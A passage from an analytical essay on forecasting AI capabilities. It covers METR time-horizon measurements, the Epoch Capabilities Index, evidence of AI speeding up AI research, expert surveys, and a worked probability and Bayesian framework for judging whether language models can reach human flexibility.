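The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reports that the abilities that matter for AI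 research are getting harder to measure.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low bar. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours. If its 50 per cent horizon was 16 hours, b is 1, and its 99 per cent horizon on the same curve is about ten minutes. METR hasn't measured a 99 per cent horizon, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate. Still, a practice that can tolerate only one wrong booking in a hundred should give more weight to the 99 per cent horizon than to the 50 per cent one.

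### An index of many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. The research institute Epoch AI presented it in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* as one score that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The method, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* sets out, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It picks the values that best reproduce the models' real scores with a formula like this:

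expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The number s is high if a benchmark separates strong models sharply from weak ones. If s is 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88 per cent, and a model 10 points below it should score 12 per cent. The method lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By June 2026 the highest score was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. In September, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167.

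Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, so the two trends roughly agree. They aren't independent, though, because both come from much the same models taking tests with clear right answers. Nobody knows what score on the index would correspond to human flexibility, so a forecaster who extends the line to 200 or 300 still can't tell whether a model at that level could do a task such as running a raffle.

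### The methods changed along the way

Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Time horizons also began to grow faster that year.

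Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. The best of them in February 2025, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6. At that rate, such models would have reached about 145 by June 2026, 17 points below the actual record. A forecaster who assumed in early 2024 that training methods would stay the same would have badly underestimated later scores.

The trend therefore describes what developers achieve while they keep changing the training, the harness and sometimes the architecture. We can't use it to forecast how an unchanged design will perform. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to harnesses and tools such as code interpreters, not to larger models alone. If he is right, an optimist can still use the trend to forecast what complete systems will do, but should be much more careful about applying it to a model that has only text and its own chain of thought.

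Some of the progress has been in answering without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes Think Fast, a set of tests that measures this ability. Using data up to April 2026, its developers had forecast a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra did much better than earlier models on problems that need many steps in sequence, which proofs about single passes suggest should be hard. This might be due to more training or to a change in the network, such as repeating some of its layers, but we can't tell which from the trend line.

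Growth can also slow when developers run out of easy ways to keep it going. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can easily use ten times as much. One that already uses half can only double it before it needs more computers. The index showed no slowdown by September 2026, but the reasoning is sound, and the trend alone can't rule out a slowdown in 2027.

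### Progress that speeds up progress

Progress could also speed up if models help to develop their successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking into this, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that pace lasted, the 14 years to the end of 2040 would bring as much progress as about 27 years at the old rate.

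METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but considers the figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other METR caveats, including that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

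In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back later. This is sensible, because the speed-up so far rules out only the view that such a shortage would prevent any gain.

### Why scores can rise without flexibility

METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR's paper adds that the surroundings mostly stay the same unless the model changes them. The tasks therefore rarely test whether a model notices that the rules have changed, as the dental practice's did on Monday. Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group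 of people.

METR accepts much of this. Its researchers found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Task length also explains only some of the failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

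The optimist's best reply is that the growth extends beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, from very different starting levels. This makes it less likely that the trend comes only from practice at coding. But most of these tests also have clear right answers, so they don't show whether models are improving at work without them.

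Data from inside AI companies reflect ordinary work more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks unaided. The estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

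From data like these, Naam calculates an 80 per cent time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this difference comes from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a task takes a newcomer, and someone who knows the project might need only a tenth of that. Dividing the index estimates by ten would still leave them three or four times as long as Naam's.

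Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This slower growth is compatible with the rapid gains on longer tasks if models learned to do more long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Researchers may also have started to hand over harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

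In its November update, METR tested models on work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and models may improve at them quickly. But a rising time horizon is least informative about this kind of work.

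### What the surveys asked, and whom

Experts answering a survey could in principle account for all this, but the questions differ so much between surveys that averaging the answers would make no sense.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them at universities. In the survey, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That figure is a share of people, not a probability, and someone who puts the chance at 40 per cent could reasonably answer "unlikely". A respondent could also expect a new approach to succeed by 2035 and still answer "very unlikely", because the question was only about scaling current ones.

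The research group AI Impacts asks about the outcome, however engineers reach it. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered its survey, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the previous year's survey, that date was 2060. AI Impacts asked other respondents in 2023 when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates o1 and later reasoning models.

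The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026, using the demanding standard described earlier. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that it happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Readers could easily take 2050 for the year by which the experts think success is more likely than not. But it applies only to the 80 per cent of cases in which the system arrives at all, so the chance by 2050 is roughly

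0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Forecasters on Metaculus expect much earlier dates. In late July 2026, their median was August 2028 for the site's easier question (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the harder one (about 1,900). Anyone can take part, so they may be unusually interested in AI, and perhaps unusually impressed by it. The easier question also depends on a short list of tests, which models will probably pass well before they can do whole jobs, judging by their record.

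Some well-known individuals expect even faster change. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said he now expected an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) in 2027. Mother Jones points out that the people giving such warnings belong to a small circle. They read and argue with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

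### How recent forecasts did

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast what the longest 50 per cent time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15. A month later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in May. Her forecast was hard to score exactly because METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours, well below her median.

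Other forecasts were also too low. The Think Fast forecast for 2028 came true in 2026. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, compared with METR's estimate of about 2. Based on recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

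*AI 2027* seems either too slow or too fast, depending on the measure. Zvi considers METR's finding at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the original scenario's estimate of the length of real research tasks that models can do is more than 100 times too high. So forecasts of test scores have recently been too low, while at least one prominent forecast of practical ability was far too high. Someone forecasting flexibility should be careful not to overestimate practical ability when correcting for the low forecasts of test scores.

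### Combining two questions

The evidence about architecture and the evidence about progress answer different questions, and a simple calculation can combine them. Let the present design be a transformer whose weights stay fixed in ordinary use, however much developers train it and whatever notes and tools they give it. Let p be the chance that this design is enough to match human flexibility at computer-based work by the end of 2040. Let q be the chance that, if it isn't enough, engineers will add what is missing by then. The total probability is

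p + (1 − p) × q

The inputs below are invented, and only show how the calculation works.

| | p | q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.3 | 34% |
| Optimist | 0.5 | 0.7 | 85% |

The sceptic is almost certain that the present design will fail, but her total is still about one in three, nearly all of it from q. If someone proved that the present design could never be enough, p would be 0 for everyone and the total would equal q. The sceptic's total would fall from 34 to 30 per cent and the optimist's from 85 to 70, if neither changed their view of q. So an argument about the present design, however good, can't by itself establish that language models will never match human flexibility.

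It could do so if the necessary additions would stop the system from being a language model. To allow for this, let r be the chance that a system with the additions still counts as one:

p + (1 − p) × q × r

If the sceptic sets r at 0.5, her total drops to 19 per cent. If she sets it at 0, her total is just p. Under the definition proposed earlier, a network that updates its weights while in use or loops its layers can still be a language model. People who define the term more narrowly will get a lower probability, even if they expect engineers to build the same systems.

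The calculation also helps to sort the surveys. The AAAI question is mostly about p, while the other three are about the total, each with its own deadline and standard. Someone could agree with the AAAI majority, set p at 0.1 for 2050, and still accept the 40 per cent that follows from the Institute's panel. That would imply a q of

(0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.33

The proofs, the failures and the comparisons with the brain also bear mainly on p. People have argued much less about q, though it matters more in both rows of the table. Several candidates for the missing additions already exist, including looped layers, newer recurrent designs and Sutton's method for learning without forgetting. If AI is speeding up AI research, that should also raise q. But finding the right addition may be the kind of open-ended research that models did so badly at in METR's November tests. New methods can also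 take a long time to arrive. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the paper that popularised backpropagation, which is longer than the time left until 2040.

It is easy to set q too high, because q is the chance of success in a world where the present design has already failed despite better training and tools. In that world, flexibility has proved harder than optimists thought, and whatever is missing may also be hard to find. An optimist who sets q equal to her general confidence in engineers has probably overlooked this.

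### Changing the number when results come in

A forecaster should also decide in advance how much a new result would change her mind. Suppose she thinks a permanent gap is as likely as not. By 2035, somebody runs the second trial proposed earlier, in which a model and new recruits learn an unfamiliar job and the rules change in the third week. If there is no permanent gap, she gives the model a 50 per cent chance of doing as well as the recruits, since it might succeed only later. If there is a permanent gap, she gives it 10 per cent, because a model could do well at one job and still be less flexible overall. Success is then five times likelier if there is no permanent gap. If the model succeeds, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a permanent gap:

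(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

If the model fails, the calculation uses the chances of failure, which are 90 per cent with a permanent gap and 50 per cent without one:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

With these numbers, success should lower her estimate from 50 to 17 per cent, while failure should raise it only to 64. Failure is weaker evidence because she expected it fairly often even without a permanent gap. If the trial took place in 2027, she would expect failure even more often, so it should change her estimate less.

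A second success at a very different job, again five times more likely if there is no permanent gap, would lower the probability of such a gap to about 4 per cent. This assumes the second result adds as much evidence as the first. If another company's model, with similar training, passed the same trial a month later, her estimate should hardly change, because she would have expected that anyway. The run of near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in autumn 2026 is likewise closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

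None of this works for a claim that predicts no result. If someone says that language models will never be truly flexible, but might pass or fail any test exactly as often as a flexible system would, then each result is as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, a person who starts at 90 per cent therefore stays there after any number of trials. The same is true of an optimist who blames every failure on the harness. Before a trial, both should write down how likely they think each result is, since it is much harder to be honest about this afterwards.
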